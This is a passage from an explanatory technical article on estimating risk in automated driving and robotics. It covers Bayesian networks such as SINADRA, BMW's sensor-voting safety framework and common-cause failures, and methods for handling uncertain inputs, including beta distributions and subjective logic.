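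*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly recommends starting with fault and event trees, which give the first indications of risk early in development. It describes modelling the statistical dependencies as imperative for the full assessment.

### SINADRA

Reich and Trapp introduced SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment) in 2020 to monitor risk with networks of this kind while a machine operates. They wanted it to imitate how people judge risk with uncertain knowledge, rather than assume the worst case. An earlier method from Fraunhofer IESE, the German software engineering research institute where SINADRA was developed, rated collision risk with measures that had to work in any situation, so it ignored what was special about each one. According to Schneider and colleagues, SINADRA's networks add the influence of road structure, lighting, weather, traffic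 rules and interactions between road users.

Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the idea into open-source software that works in four steps:

1. It determines what kind of situation the vehicle is in.
2. A Bayesian network predicts what another road user intends to do.
3. From these intentions, the software generates a distribution of possible paths.
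4. It assesses the risk of those paths.

The network belongs to the second step, so its direct output is a probability of behaviour. To illustrate with invented numbers how this becomes a risk, suppose the network gives a 2% probability that the car ahead will brake hard on an open road, and 60% when a pedestrian is approaching a crossing in front of it. If a collision occurs in 5% of the possible paths with hard braking and 0.1% of those without, the probability of a collision rises from 0.2% to 3%. The estimate rises before the car ahead slows down, whereas methods that only track speeds and positions can register the change only after it does.

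Reich and colleagues demonstrated the software by estimating the risk from a braking car in CARLA, a driving simulator. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a SINADRA network connected to a controller that plans the car's movements. The controller keeps the probability of violating a safety constraint below a chosen limit, with an emergency brake as a backup. The car drove less cautiously without additional safety violations. This result is encouraging, although the emergency brake may partly explain it. It doesn't show whether cars brake in 60% of the cases in which the network predicts a 60% probability of braking.

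Researchers have applied the same approach to other machines. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (2022) applies dynamic risk models to mobile robots that share their space with workers. Without these models, the robots would stop whenever their path crossed a worst-case zone around a person. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) uses SINADRA in search-and-rescue drones to estimate how serious it would be to have missed somebody. If it would be very serious, the drone scans the area again. Otherwise, it moves on.

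In their test, the drone descended when the uncertainty exceeded 90%. At the lower altitude, the uncertainty was about 75% and the accuracy of the search was 99.8%. Besides SINADRA, two other monitors contributed to the uncertainty figure, one that compares camera images with the training data and one that examines activity inside the neural network. Nikolaou and colleagues give no accuracy for the higher altitude, so we can't tell how much the descent helped. The 75% can't be the probability that a detection is wrong, because the accuracy would then be about 25%. The uncertainty figure may work well as a trigger for descending, but it isn't suitable for use as a probability in a risk calculation.

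### A network for automated parking

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance show how to build a Bayesian network from a hazard analysis for a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. They start with a graph of the car's abilities and the conditions each depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for instance, depends on the weather, the sun's position and the lighting. They then trace the hazard, a failure to detect something in the car's path, through the events around it and list the conditions relevant to each. Rain and fog affect detection, a wet or snow-covered surface affects braking, and the car's speed affects both.

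Each condition gets measurable boundaries. Rain is heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and fog has five levels according to visibility. A decision tree can refine the limits of safe operation using simulated drives, but the published example shows why a person should check the result. In one branch, with more than 1.84 centimetres of rain an hour and a speed above 57 kilometres an hour, the rules permit operation if visibility is at most 2.6 kilometres and forbid it if visibility is better. (That is also a remarkable speed for parking.)

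The fault tree then supplies the structure of the network. The paper describes the output of an AND gate as the product of its inputs' probabilities, which is correct only if the inputs are independent. Rain, poor light and low speed are unlikely to be independent in a car park, so the tables of zeros and ones are the safer choice.

Experts fill in the first tables, and operational or simulated data can refine them later. Three connected networks cover the training data, the detector's uncertainty and the quality of testing. The software measures the detector's uncertainty by repeating a prediction with random parts of the neural network switched off and calculating how much the answers vary. For the training data, one input is the number of relevant scenes divided by the total number of samples. If 400 of 10,000 images show pedestrians in fog, the figure is 4%. Adding 10,000 images taken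 in clear weather would halve it, even though the number of foggy images would stay the same.

The result is confidence in the safety evidence, not the probability of hitting a pedestrian. If it starts to rain, the software can lower the confidence that the training data and tests cover the current conditions, which is a good reason to drive more slowly or hand over control. But a confidence of 70% does not mean that the car will fail to detect three pedestrians in ten, and failing to detect a pedestrian does not always lead to a collision. To calculate the probability of a collision, an analyst would need a network whose last variable is the risk event, with probability tables based on how often it occurs.

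The work is a proof of concept. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the network in CARLA while a program changed the weather, and the network produced confidence values during the drive. They do not report comparing these values with the detector's errors.

*A Bayesian Network Augmentation of JARUS SORA 2.5* (2026), also a proof of concept, keeps the fixed decision steps of an established drone risk assessment and adds a network only where the operating conditions are uncertain. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) mentions a network by Dittrich and Woern (2016) that estimates risk during operation.

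### The case for networks, and the objection

Fenton and Neil argue that networks are most useful where there are few records of past failures but plenty of expert knowledge. A network can take some tables from data and others from experts, and it still works when an input is missing. If the light meter in the robot cell breaks, the calculation uses the 20% base rate for dim light.

Their other main argument is that a network can represent causes, while a statistical model fitted to past data may miss even obvious ones. They mention a model that predicted how many software defects testers would find. It failed to predict that testers would find none if they did no testing, because the data contained too few such cases. A network with an arrow from testing to defects found gets this right.

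*Combining evidence in risk analysis using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton and Neil, 2004) gives a safety example in which a company wants a probability of at least 95% that a component will cause no failures in ten years. The average for all components is 48%. For a component from an excellent supplier, with requirements of medium complexity and heavy use, the network gives 70%. If the best possible testing then finds no faults, the probability exceeds 95% and the company can accept the component. If the testing was very poor, however, the probability falls back to roughly what it was before the test, because poor testing would have found no faults whether or not there were any. Likewise, when a monitor in the robot cell raises no alarm, the network should take into account how well the monitor detects problems.

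These are good arguments, although Fenton and Neil have a commercial interest. Fenton was chief executive and Neil chief technology officer of Agena, which sells software for building such networks. They also overstate the case when they write that other approaches can't be used to reason from effects to causes. Bayes' rule is enough for this without a network, as the odds form shows.

A Bayesian network depends on the judgement of whoever chooses the arrows and fills in the tables. SERENE Partners accept that different people and organisations will arrive at different networks, because their experience differs. The chain of causes also has no natural end. Poor code may come from a poor specification, which may come from poor training, which may come from company policy, and so on up to the government. The manual advises stopping when further causes are no longer worth the effort.

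How much this matters is visible in the robot cell, where a single arrow from light to speed decided whether darkness after an alarm was reassuring. The table entries can have the same effect. Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy (2019), in *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)*, recommend checking this with a *sensitivity analysis*, which varies the entries over a plausible range and shows how the output changes. Take the 60% probability of a false alarm in dim light, in the version without the extra arrow:

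| False alarms in dim light | Missed hand after an alarm | After an alarm in dim light |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 63% |
| 40% | 46% | 46% |
| 60% | 40% | 36% |
| 80% | 35% | 30% |

At 40% the darkness makes no difference, and at 20% it makes a miss more likely. An expert who has to guess this number could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

Every method depends on judgement, but a Bayesian network at least makes that judgement visible. This is an advantage over RiskML's default weights or an unexamined assumption of independence, because a colleague who disagrees can point to the arrow or number in question. The assumptions can still be wrong, though, and a result such as "11%" looks just as precise when every table behind it is a guess. The result may also be limited by what the experts know, as in the RISCOSS network, which predicted ratings rather than delays.

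The factory can base some of these choices on data. It can settle the question about light and speed by logging both for a few weeks. The false alarms are harder to count because the detector's own records don't show its misses. The factory would have to install a second sensor that works in the dark or go through the recordings by hand.

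## How was the risk of an approved automated car estimated?

BMW used several of the methods described so far, including Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation, to develop an automated driving system and get it approved. The system, Personal Pilot L3, drove the 7 Series through motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. As a Level 3 system, it let drivers look away from the road but required them to take over when alerted. It had cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*. BMWBLOG reports that it did not work in construction zones, in rain or in wintry weather below 3°C.

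*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains how BMW estimated the risk. Moritz Werling of BMW wrote it with Rainer Faller of exida and Wolfgang Betz of Eracons, both engineering firms, and Daniel Straub of the Technical University of Munich. They are describing their own framework, and they warn that they chose their examples for clarity, which made them somewhat less realistic, especially in the numbers. The figures below therefore illustrate the method and don't show how safe the car was.

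### What the standards leave open

Three ISO documents apply to a car like this. One of them, ISO 26262, covers hardware and software faults. Engineers list the ways the car could malfunction and rate each hazard by how often the situation occurs, how well people can control it and how severe the harm would be. The rating determines which design and test measures they must follow.

ISO 26262 takes the specification as given. If nobody specified that the car should slow down for potholes, hitting one at full speed doesn't count as a malfunction. The standard also calls for engineers to fix every error they find. That is impossible for a component that detects pedestrians, because it will still miss some however much they improve it.

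ISO 21448 covers these remaining errors. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) goes through the standard clause by clause. Engineers have to set a limit for the remaining risk, look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, and show that the car stays within the limit in known and unknown scenarios. They must also keep monitoring the car after release. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to machine learning, with more emphasis on data and tools.

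For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking the limit for the whole car down into requirements for its components. Werling and colleagues criticize the standard for being vague about how to do this, and ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that it has already been done. Their framework is meant to show how to do it.

The alternative is to test the whole car on the road, which takes far too long. BMW's limit is a *positive risk balance*, meaning that the car must injure people less often than human drivers do. The example in the paper assumes 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours of manual driving. For a test in which no such injury occurs, Betschinske and colleagues give the formula from ISO 21448:

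test time = −ln(α) / acceptable rate

Here α is the accepted chance that a car above the limit passes. With α at 5%, the test takes 20 million hours, or more than two years for a thousand cars driving day and night. If a severe injury led to a redesign, the test would have to start again.

### From a scenario to a failure probability

The framework divides driving into hazard scenarios and calculates an injury rate for each. For a short scenario, such as another car cutting in, the formula is

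injury rate = scenario rate × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Each probability applies once the earlier steps have happened. Some scenarios last longer, such as following a truck, and the car can fail at any moment while they do. The formula then becomes

injury rate = share of driving time × rate of hazardous behaviour × P(collision) × P(injury)

Like BMW, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies exposure, crash probability and consequences, and adds up the results over all scenarios.

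Engineers first use the formula to sort scenarios. In one example, a tree falls into the gap between the car and the one ahead about 6 times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacts and always crashes, a 10% chance of severe injury gives 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, so they accept the risk. In another example, automatic lane changes would need a lower failure rate than the planned sensors seem able to achieve, so they drop the function.

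The main example is a partially blocked lane. The car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes, and the stopped vehicle is then in the automated car's path. This happens once in 50 hours. If the automated car doesn't react, it is certain to crash, and one crash in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore have a fatal crash every 500 hours. The engineers allow one fatal crash in a billion hours, so the car may fail to react in at most one in two million encounters. By Laplace's rule, showing this directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, or 100 million hours of driving.

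As in ReSonAte, multiplying averages gives a wrong result when one condition affects several steps. Werling and colleagues give the example of trucks, which can be harder to track because of their length and may also cause different injuries in a collision. An analyst can account for this by treating trucks and cars as separate scenarios.

### Two votes out of three

Since nobody can test the whole system two million times, the engineers build it from parts that need less testing. In the example, radar, camera and lidar each have their own software for detecting obstacles, and the car makes an emergency stop when at least two of the three request it. This is *two-out-of-three voting*. (The real car had a slightly more complicated design.)

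The number of votes is a compromise between missing a person and braking for nobody. Suppose each sensor makes either mistake in 0.1% of cases, independently of the others:

| Votes needed | Car misses a person | Car brakes for nobody |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| Two | 3 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Three | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

In the paper's calculation, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 representative encounters. Laplace's rule turns these counts into miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss:

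P(failure) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The first three terms each cover one pair of sensors. Encounters that all three sensors miss appear in all of them, so the last term removes two of the three copies. The result is 1.1 in 100,000. To get the same estimate by testing the car as a black box, engineers would need about 100,000 clean stops, so the design cuts the testing by a factor of about 100. (When the paper returns to the same counts later, it misprints the three miss rates as a tenth of their value.)

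Most of the 1.1 in 100,000 comes from the imaginary failures that Laplace's rule adds. The raw miss rates of 0%, 0.1% and 0.2% would give only 0.2 in 100,000. Adding these failures makes the estimate more cautious, but the assumption that the sensors miss independently is much less cautious.

### When fog affects all three sensors

Suppose each sensor misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear air and 10% in fog, and 1% of encounters happen in fog. Within each weather condition, the sensors' misses are independent. Each sensor's average miss rate is then about 0.2%, or two misses in 1,000 encounters, similar to the counts in BMW's example.

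| Weather | Share of encounters | Each sensor misses | At least two miss | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.03 in 10,000 |
| Fog | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 2.8 in 10,000 |
| Total | | | | 2.8 in 10,000 |
| Using the average miss rate | 100% | 0.2% | 0.0012% | 0.12 in 10,000 |

The correct figure is about 24 times the one calculated from the average miss rates, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of encounters that occur in fog. Safety engineers call this *common-cause failure*.

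A test of 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal the problem. In about three out of four such tests, no two sensors would miss the same person, so the results would look like those of independent sensors.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a useful approximation for two sensors with the same small miss rate p:

P(both miss) ≈ correlation × p + p²

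In the fog example, a correlation of about 0.05 between two sensors, which most statisticians would call negligible, accounts for most of the result. With p at 0.2%, the first term, which is due to the correlation, is 1 in 10,000. The second term, which would be the whole result if the sensors were independent, is 0.04 in 10,000.

The car could refuse to drive in fog, as it did in rain. That would reduce the failure probability to 0.03 in 10,000, but only if the car always recognises fog. If it misses fog in one foggy encounter out of ten, the probability is 0.3 in 10,000. Adding sensors helps little if the same fog affects them too. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) therefore recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors.

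### Screening for the factors that matter

Werling and colleagues use *factor screening* to find out which conditions, such as fog, engineers need to allow for. Experts list the conditions that might affect a sensor and choose a low and a high value for each. The team then stages encounters with dummy targets on a test track and records the raw sensor data, so that it can replay the same encounters through every new version of the software.

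In the paper's example, the team wants to know whether four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects the vehicle blocking the lane: the vehicle's sideways offset, its angle, the automated car's speed and precipitation. One approach is to start with all four at their low values and raise one at a time. This gives five combinations, which the team repeats 20 times each. In these 100 runs, only offset and speed have a clear effect.

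The other approach, a *factorial design*, tries all 16 combinations of low and high values, six times each. These 96 runs show that the angle matters too, together with the car's speed. The example's data come from an invented formula, so one can check why the first approach missed this:

result = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

Each x is −1 for the low value and +1 for the high one, with x₁ for offset, x₂ for angle and x₃ for speed. At low speed, the two terms containing the angle cancel out. At high speed, they add up to −4x₂, so turning the vehicle lowers the result by 8, which is much larger than the noise of about 1. The one-at-a-time design varied the angle only at low speed, so it would have missed this effect however many runs it used.

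The factorial design is also more precise. Its confidence intervals are about a third narrower because it uses all 96 runs to estimate each factor, while the other design uses only 40 of its 100.

When there are many factors, engineers can't test every combination, so they test a selection and assume that effects which need three or more factors at once are negligible. This assumption is often correct, but they could miss a danger that arises only with a dark vehicle at night in drizzle.

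Under the framework, engineers keep a factor in the model if it weakly affects several sensors. Somebody who looked at each sensor separately would probably drop it. The rule matters particularly for voting, because a weak effect on all three sensors can do more damage than a strong effect on one.

### Modelling the dependence

In the next step, the *dependent performance analysis*, the engineers connect the factors, the sensors and the rest of the car in a Bayesian network. For example, rain makes the car detect obstacles later and also makes the road slippery, so the engineers must not treat detection distance and braking distance as independent.

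For outright misses, the engineers split the test data by the common cause and apply Laplace's rule to each part. They then calculate the vote separately for fog and clear air, as in the table above, and weight the results.

Splitting the data also shows which conditions have too little of it. Of 1,000 encounters, only about ten are foggy. Even if no sensor misses anyone in those ten, Laplace's rule gives each sensor a miss probability of 1 in 12 in fog, so the probability that at least two sensors miss is about 2%. Since 1% of encounters are foggy, this adds 2 in 10,000 to the total, almost 20 times the original estimate for all weather. The engineers would have to stage many more encounters in fog to find out whether the risk is really that high.

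This works for common causes that somebody has identified. For the rest, Werling and colleagues rely on sensors that use different physical principles and on separate training data for each. They mention statistical models for dependent failures, but say the parameters are hard to estimate because failures are rare. One such model is the beta-factor model, in which a fixed share of each sensor's misses affects all the sensors at once. If each sensor misses 0.2% and the share is 1%, joint misses add 2 in 100,000, more than the whole estimate for independent sensors.

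ISO 21448 allows engineers to use redundancy to reduce testing. According to Betschinske and colleagues, they then have to check that the channels don't fail for the same reasons, or include the dependence in their statistics. The paper mentions a beta-binomial model, which lets the sensors' common miss rate vary from one encounter to the next. With an average miss rate of 0.2% and a correlation of 0.05, the model predicts that the vote misses in 2.9 of 10,000 encounters, close to the result in the fog example. An engineer can use the model without knowing that fog is the cause, but still has to know the correlation.

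### Do separate training data make errors independent?

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of paired neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images reduced the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.66. Using a different network design made almost no difference.

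They also grouped the images by how uncertain the networks were, to test whether the errors were independent among images of similar difficulty. The errors were correlated in every group, with the lowest correlations, 0.23 to 0.45, in the most uncertain group and values close to 1 in the most certain. Grouping encounters by a known factor, as the dependent performance analysis does, may therefore leave a good deal of dependence within each group.

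Training the networks to make different errors could bring the average correlation down to zero, but they then made more errors. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different side, as a stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation more effectively. The correlation was still too high to allow the reduction in testing that would be possible if the errors were independent.

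These were simple networks with error rates of roughly 10% to 30%, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that the results don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. I expect real sensors to do better, since lidar, unlike a camera, doesn't depend on daylight, but they would have to do much better. Three independent sensors could each miss about 4 in 10,000 encounters and still meet the target of one failure in two million. If the correlation were only 0.01, any given pair would both miss in about 4 in a million encounters, already eight times the target.

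Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation between sensor failures to be low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. The hundredfold saving in BMW's example therefore depends on how strong the physical and technical reasons are for believing that the sensors fail independently.

### From the factors to a crash speed

The framework doesn't classify detections only as hits or misses, because a sensor that detects an obstacle late is still useful. Instead, it simulates what happens under realistic combinations of conditions, many of which come from customers' cars.

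For a single factor, such as the car's speed, the engineers fit a standard distribution to the recorded values. For factors that vary together, they use a *copula*, which describes the dependence between the factors separately from each factor's own distribution. They first replace each value with its position in its distribution, so that 0.99 means higher than 99% of values, and then model how these positions vary together. In the example, the positions for the vehicle's intrusion into the lane and its sideways offset have a correlation of 0.24.

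The example uses a *Gaussian copula*, which links the two factors in the same way as a joint normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.24, both factors are in their top 1% at the same time about four times as often as they would be if they were independent. The choice of copula matters because crashes tend to come from extreme combinations, and a Gaussian copula can underestimate how often these occur if the factors are more strongly linked at the extremes than it assumes.

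A regression then predicts each sensor's detection distance from the factors. In the example, the factors explain 48% of the variation in the logarithm of the distance, and the remaining 52% is simulated as random noise. If the noise is independent across sensors, the vote will usually correct one late detection. But an omitted factor, such as spray from the car ahead, could delay all three sensors. Werling and colleagues recommend modeling the noise with a copula when the data show such a correlation.

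The car starts to react when the second of the three sensors requests braking. The simulation calculates

crash speed = √(v² − 2 × deceleration × distance left when braking starts)

where v is the speed before braking. If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

Suppose the car drives at 60 kilometres an hour, reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at the paper's value of 7 metres per second squared. It needs about 28 metres to stop. If the sensors detect the vehicle at 50, 20 and 10 metres, the car has 12 metres left when it starts to brake and hits the vehicle at 39 kilometres an hour. If the second sensor detects the vehicle at 25 metres, the crash speed drops to 24 kilometres an hour. A pass-or-fail model would treat both cases as crashes at 60 kilometres an hour.

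The probability of injury depends on the crash speed and the masses of the two vehicles. If the car hits a stationary car of the same mass, its speed changes by half the crash speed. If it hits a stationary truck nine times as heavy, its speed changes by 90% of the crash speed.

### Simulation and sensitivity analysis

For the blocked lane, Werling and colleagues simulated 100,000 encounters. In each, the computer first drew the conditions, then drew the detection distances and failures that depend on them, and then calculated the crash speed and the probability of injury. The average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 per 100,000 encounters, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 6.7.

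At one encounter every 50 hours, the estimated rate is 1.1 injuries per million hours. The limit for the whole car, across all scenarios, is the assumed human-driver rate of 0.15 per million hours, so this scenario alone produces about seven times the limit. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for a common cause that the estimate omits.

The engineers use sensitivity analysis to find out what to change. A global analysis measures how the estimated risk varies across the whole range of each input. Here the car's speed dominates the risk, because a faster car detects the obstacle later and needs longer to stop. More accurate steering and braking would hardly reduce the risk. A local analysis slightly changes one setting, such as a software threshold, and measures the change in risk.

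To reduce the risk, the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, because vehicles in the fleet data stop between lanes due to congestion in the next lane. They use the local analysis to choose a limit that keeps the risk within budget. Removing the delay while the sensors' software confirms a detection would also reduce the risk, but the car would brake more often for obstacles that aren't there. Lowering the top speed would make the system available much less often.

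This shows why a simulation is useful for more than its final number. But sensitivity analysis can only vary what is in the model. If the three sensors are modelled with independent noise, there is no correlation to vary, so independence, the most important assumption in the calculation, will never appear among the influential inputs. It would be easy to add the correlation as an input and see how the result changes at 0.01 or 0.05.

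### What happened after the release

Werling and colleagues want a manufacturer to keep checking the model against the cars on the road. In their example, a team reviews every case where a car stops itself because it can't continue safely, and switches the system off on stretches of road where these stops cluster. They write that Personal Pilot L3 is "operating within the expected norms", but give no figures for hours driven, emergency stops or accidents, so a reader can't compare the predicted risk with what happened.

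Even if the fleet drove a million hours without a severe injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million hours at 95% confidence, 20 times the rate assumed for human drivers. The individual steps of the estimate can be checked with much less driving. In the example, a fleet meets a blocked lane every 50 hours, so 10,000 hours would give about 200 encounters in which to compare the predicted detection distances with the recorded ones.

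The outside studies assess the kind of method BMW used, not BMW's calculation. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work was funded by the car parts maker Continental, compared ten ways to reduce road testing, including redundancy. They found shortcomings in all ten and concluded that none can fully replace road testing. They think redundancy has a clear mathematical basis, but engineers need to know the system's inner workings in detail to use it, which makes it hard for an outsider to check.

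New cars will add little to the field data for now. BMW planned to drop the system in its April 2026 update of the 7 Series, two years after introducing the system, because it was expensive and usable in few situations (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*, 2026). In November, Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reported that BMW cited weak demand but was continuing development.

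## What if the inputs are themselves uncertain?

BMW's calculation depends on how well each sensor works in fog, and its inputs can be uncertain in three ways. The condition may be uncertain, because the software on the road can't tell whether a light haze counts as fog. The probability may be uncertain, because a sensor's miss rate in fog comes from only ten encounters. If nobody has tested the sensor in fog, experts may also disagree, with one engineer putting the miss rate at 1% and another at 20%.

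### An uncertain condition

If the condition is uncertain, the solution is to average the risk over the possible conditions, as for dim and bright light in the robot cell, but with each condition now weighted by its probability given the reading. In the example with three sensors, at least two of them miss a pedestrian in 2.8% of encounters in fog and 0.0003% in clear air. If the readings leave a 10% probability of fog, the risk is 10% × 2.8% + 90% × 0.0003%, or 0.28%. Software that uses only the most probable condition, clear air, would give a risk of 0.0003%, about 900 times too low.

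Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that averaging the probabilities is exactly right when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. In one example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% probability of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% probability if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both cities are equally likely, the claim's probability is the average, 55%.

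When an input is uncertain, the risk should be averaged over the input's possible values, not calculated from their average. In the robot cell with uniform speeds, the distance was too small 28% of the time at 0.9 metres and never at 1.2 metres or more. Suppose a poor camera image leaves two equally likely distances, 0.9 and 1.5 metres. The average distance is 1.2 metres, which would give a risk of zero, but the average risk is 14%.

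Averaging also assumes that the reading gives no further information about the event once the condition is known. This assumption fails if the fog reading comes from the same camera that has to detect the pedestrian, because a dirty lens can impair both the reading and the detection.

Uncertain conditions also make it harder to learn failure rates from experience. Herd and colleagues divide each observation among the possible situations. If the probabilities are 80% for one situation and 20% for another, a failure adds 0.8 to the first failure count and 0.2 to the second. This method is simple, but it pulls the estimated failure rates for different situations closer together. Suppose a sensor misses 10% of pedestrians in fog and 0.1% in clear air, and that the probability of fog, given the readings, is 80% in half of the encounters and 20% in the other half. Even with unlimited data, the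 estimates settle at 6.8% for fog and 3.3% for clear air, and the clear-air estimate is about 33 times the true rate.

A miss is itself evidence of fog, but the method does not use it. When the reading gives fog a probability of 20%, a miss raises it to 96%, so nearly all of that failure should be counted under fog. Statisticians correct for this with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternately re-estimates the miss rates and the weights. Herd and colleagues tested their method in a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 cycles. The estimates approached the true failure rates, but the program was always given the actual situation.

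### An uncertain probability

Suppose a detector missed 1 hand in 8 trials in one hall and 19 in 98 in another. Laplace's rule gives 2/10 and 20/100, so both estimates are 20%, but the second is much more certain. A *beta distribution* shows the difference by giving every possible value p of the miss probability a density:

density of p ∝ p^misses × (1 − p)^hits

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". This version assumes that all values of p are equally probable before the first trial, and its mean is given by Laplace's rule.

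| Data | Estimate | 95% range for p | Probability that p exceeds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 20% | 3% to 48% | 20% |
| 19 in 98 | 20% | 13% to 28% | 1% |

*Aleatoric* uncertainty is chance variation in the world, which makes the detector miss one hand and find the next. The width of the beta distribution represents *epistemic* uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more trials would reduce.

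The width makes no difference for a single encounter, where the probability of a miss is 20% in both halls, but it matters when the same unknown p applies several times. The probability that the detector finds all of the next ten hands is 21% in the first hall and 12% in the second, compared with 11% for a detector known to miss exactly 20%. With little data, there is a fair chance that the detector is much better or much worse than it seems.

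Uncertainty about p also affects redundancy. Suppose the first hall installs two detectors of the same type, whose misses are independent for any given p. Multiplying 20% by 20% gives a 4% probability that both miss, but averaging p² over the beta distribution gives 5.5%. The unknown p acts as a common cause, because if one detector is worse than expected, the other is too.

The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. If the analyst starts from an expected miss rate of 50%, as Laplace's rule does, eight trials without a miss give an estimate of 10%. If the analyst instead starts from 0.1%, with the same weight of two imaginary trials, the estimate is 0.02%. A few trials provide almost no information about the rate of a rare event, so the estimate mostly reflects the starting assumption.

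### Subjective logic

*Subjective logic* expresses the same data as an *opinion*, which divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Jøsang, in *The Cumulative Rule for Belief Fusion*, gives the conversion, with a weight of 2 for the starting assumption:

belief = misses / (trials + 2)
disbelief = hits / (trials + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (trials + 2)

To get back to a single probability, one adds a share of the uncertainty to the belief:

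probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

The base rate here is the probability assumed before any trial, 50% in this example.

| Data | Belief in a miss | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 19 in 98 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 20% |

The uncertainty depends only on the number of trials, so it doesn't measure the width of the distribution of p. With 98 trials it is 0.02 whether the detector missed no hands or 49, although the standard deviation of p is five times larger in the second case. At a base rate of 50%, even an uncertainty of 0.02 adds one percentage point to the estimate, which is far too much for BMW's target of one failure in two million encounters.

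Herd and colleagues calculated opinions for the object detector that found 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. The uncertainty was 0.083 in those conditions, compared with 0.0005 in clear daylight. Changing the base rate from 10% to 90% raised the estimated detection probability from 22% to 28% in the fog, but by less than 0.1 percentage points in daylight. They also combined the opinions for all situations into one. This gave the same detection probability as pooling all the data, 65.3%, but 21 times the uncertainty. The pooled figure does not account for how little is known about the rare situations and their frequency.

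Opinions from several sources can be combined in different ways. *Cumulative fusion* adds up the trials behind them. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) gives the formula, with b for belief and u for uncertainty:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)
u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

For the two halls, this gives a belief of 0.185 and an uncertainty of 0.0185, the same opinion as 20 misses in 106 trials would give. The result is correct if no trial is counted twice and both halls have the same miss probability.

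If two programs analyse the same 98 recordings, cumulative fusion treats them as 196 trials and halves the uncertainty, although there are no new data. *Averaging fusion* takes the mean of the counts and leaves the uncertainty at 0.02. According to *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007), averaging fusion suits observers who have assessed the same evidence and may have interpreted it differently. If only some of the recordings overlap, neither rule is right, and counting each recording once is better.

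Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, compare the rules on three sources with probabilities of 40%, 60% and 80% and uncertainties of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2:

| Fusion rule | Probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 72% | 0.14 |
| Averaging | 67% | 0.33 |
| Weighted average, more weight for confident sources | 71% | 0.29 |
| Dempster's rule | 78% | 0.08 |

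The probabilities are fairly close, but the uncertainty varies by a factor of four. Choosing a rule therefore largely means assuming how much the sources overlap.

An analyst who doubts a source can also *discount* its opinion. In the usual version, a reliability of 0.5 halves belief and disbelief and moves the rest to uncertainty. For the second hall, this raises the probability of a miss from 20% to 35%, because more of the result comes from the 50% base rate. With a base rate of 0.1%, discounting would lower the probability to about 10%, so doubting a report of danger would make the machine look safer.

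Fusion can't correct for evidence assigned to the wrong condition. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving some of the clear-daylight cases into other situations. If 1% of them, about 42 people, ended up in the foggy group of 22, the estimated detection probability there would rise from 25% to 51%. By the formula, the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, although Herd and colleagues describe it as rising. This lower uncertainty would make the new estimate look better supported, even though it would be badly wrong.

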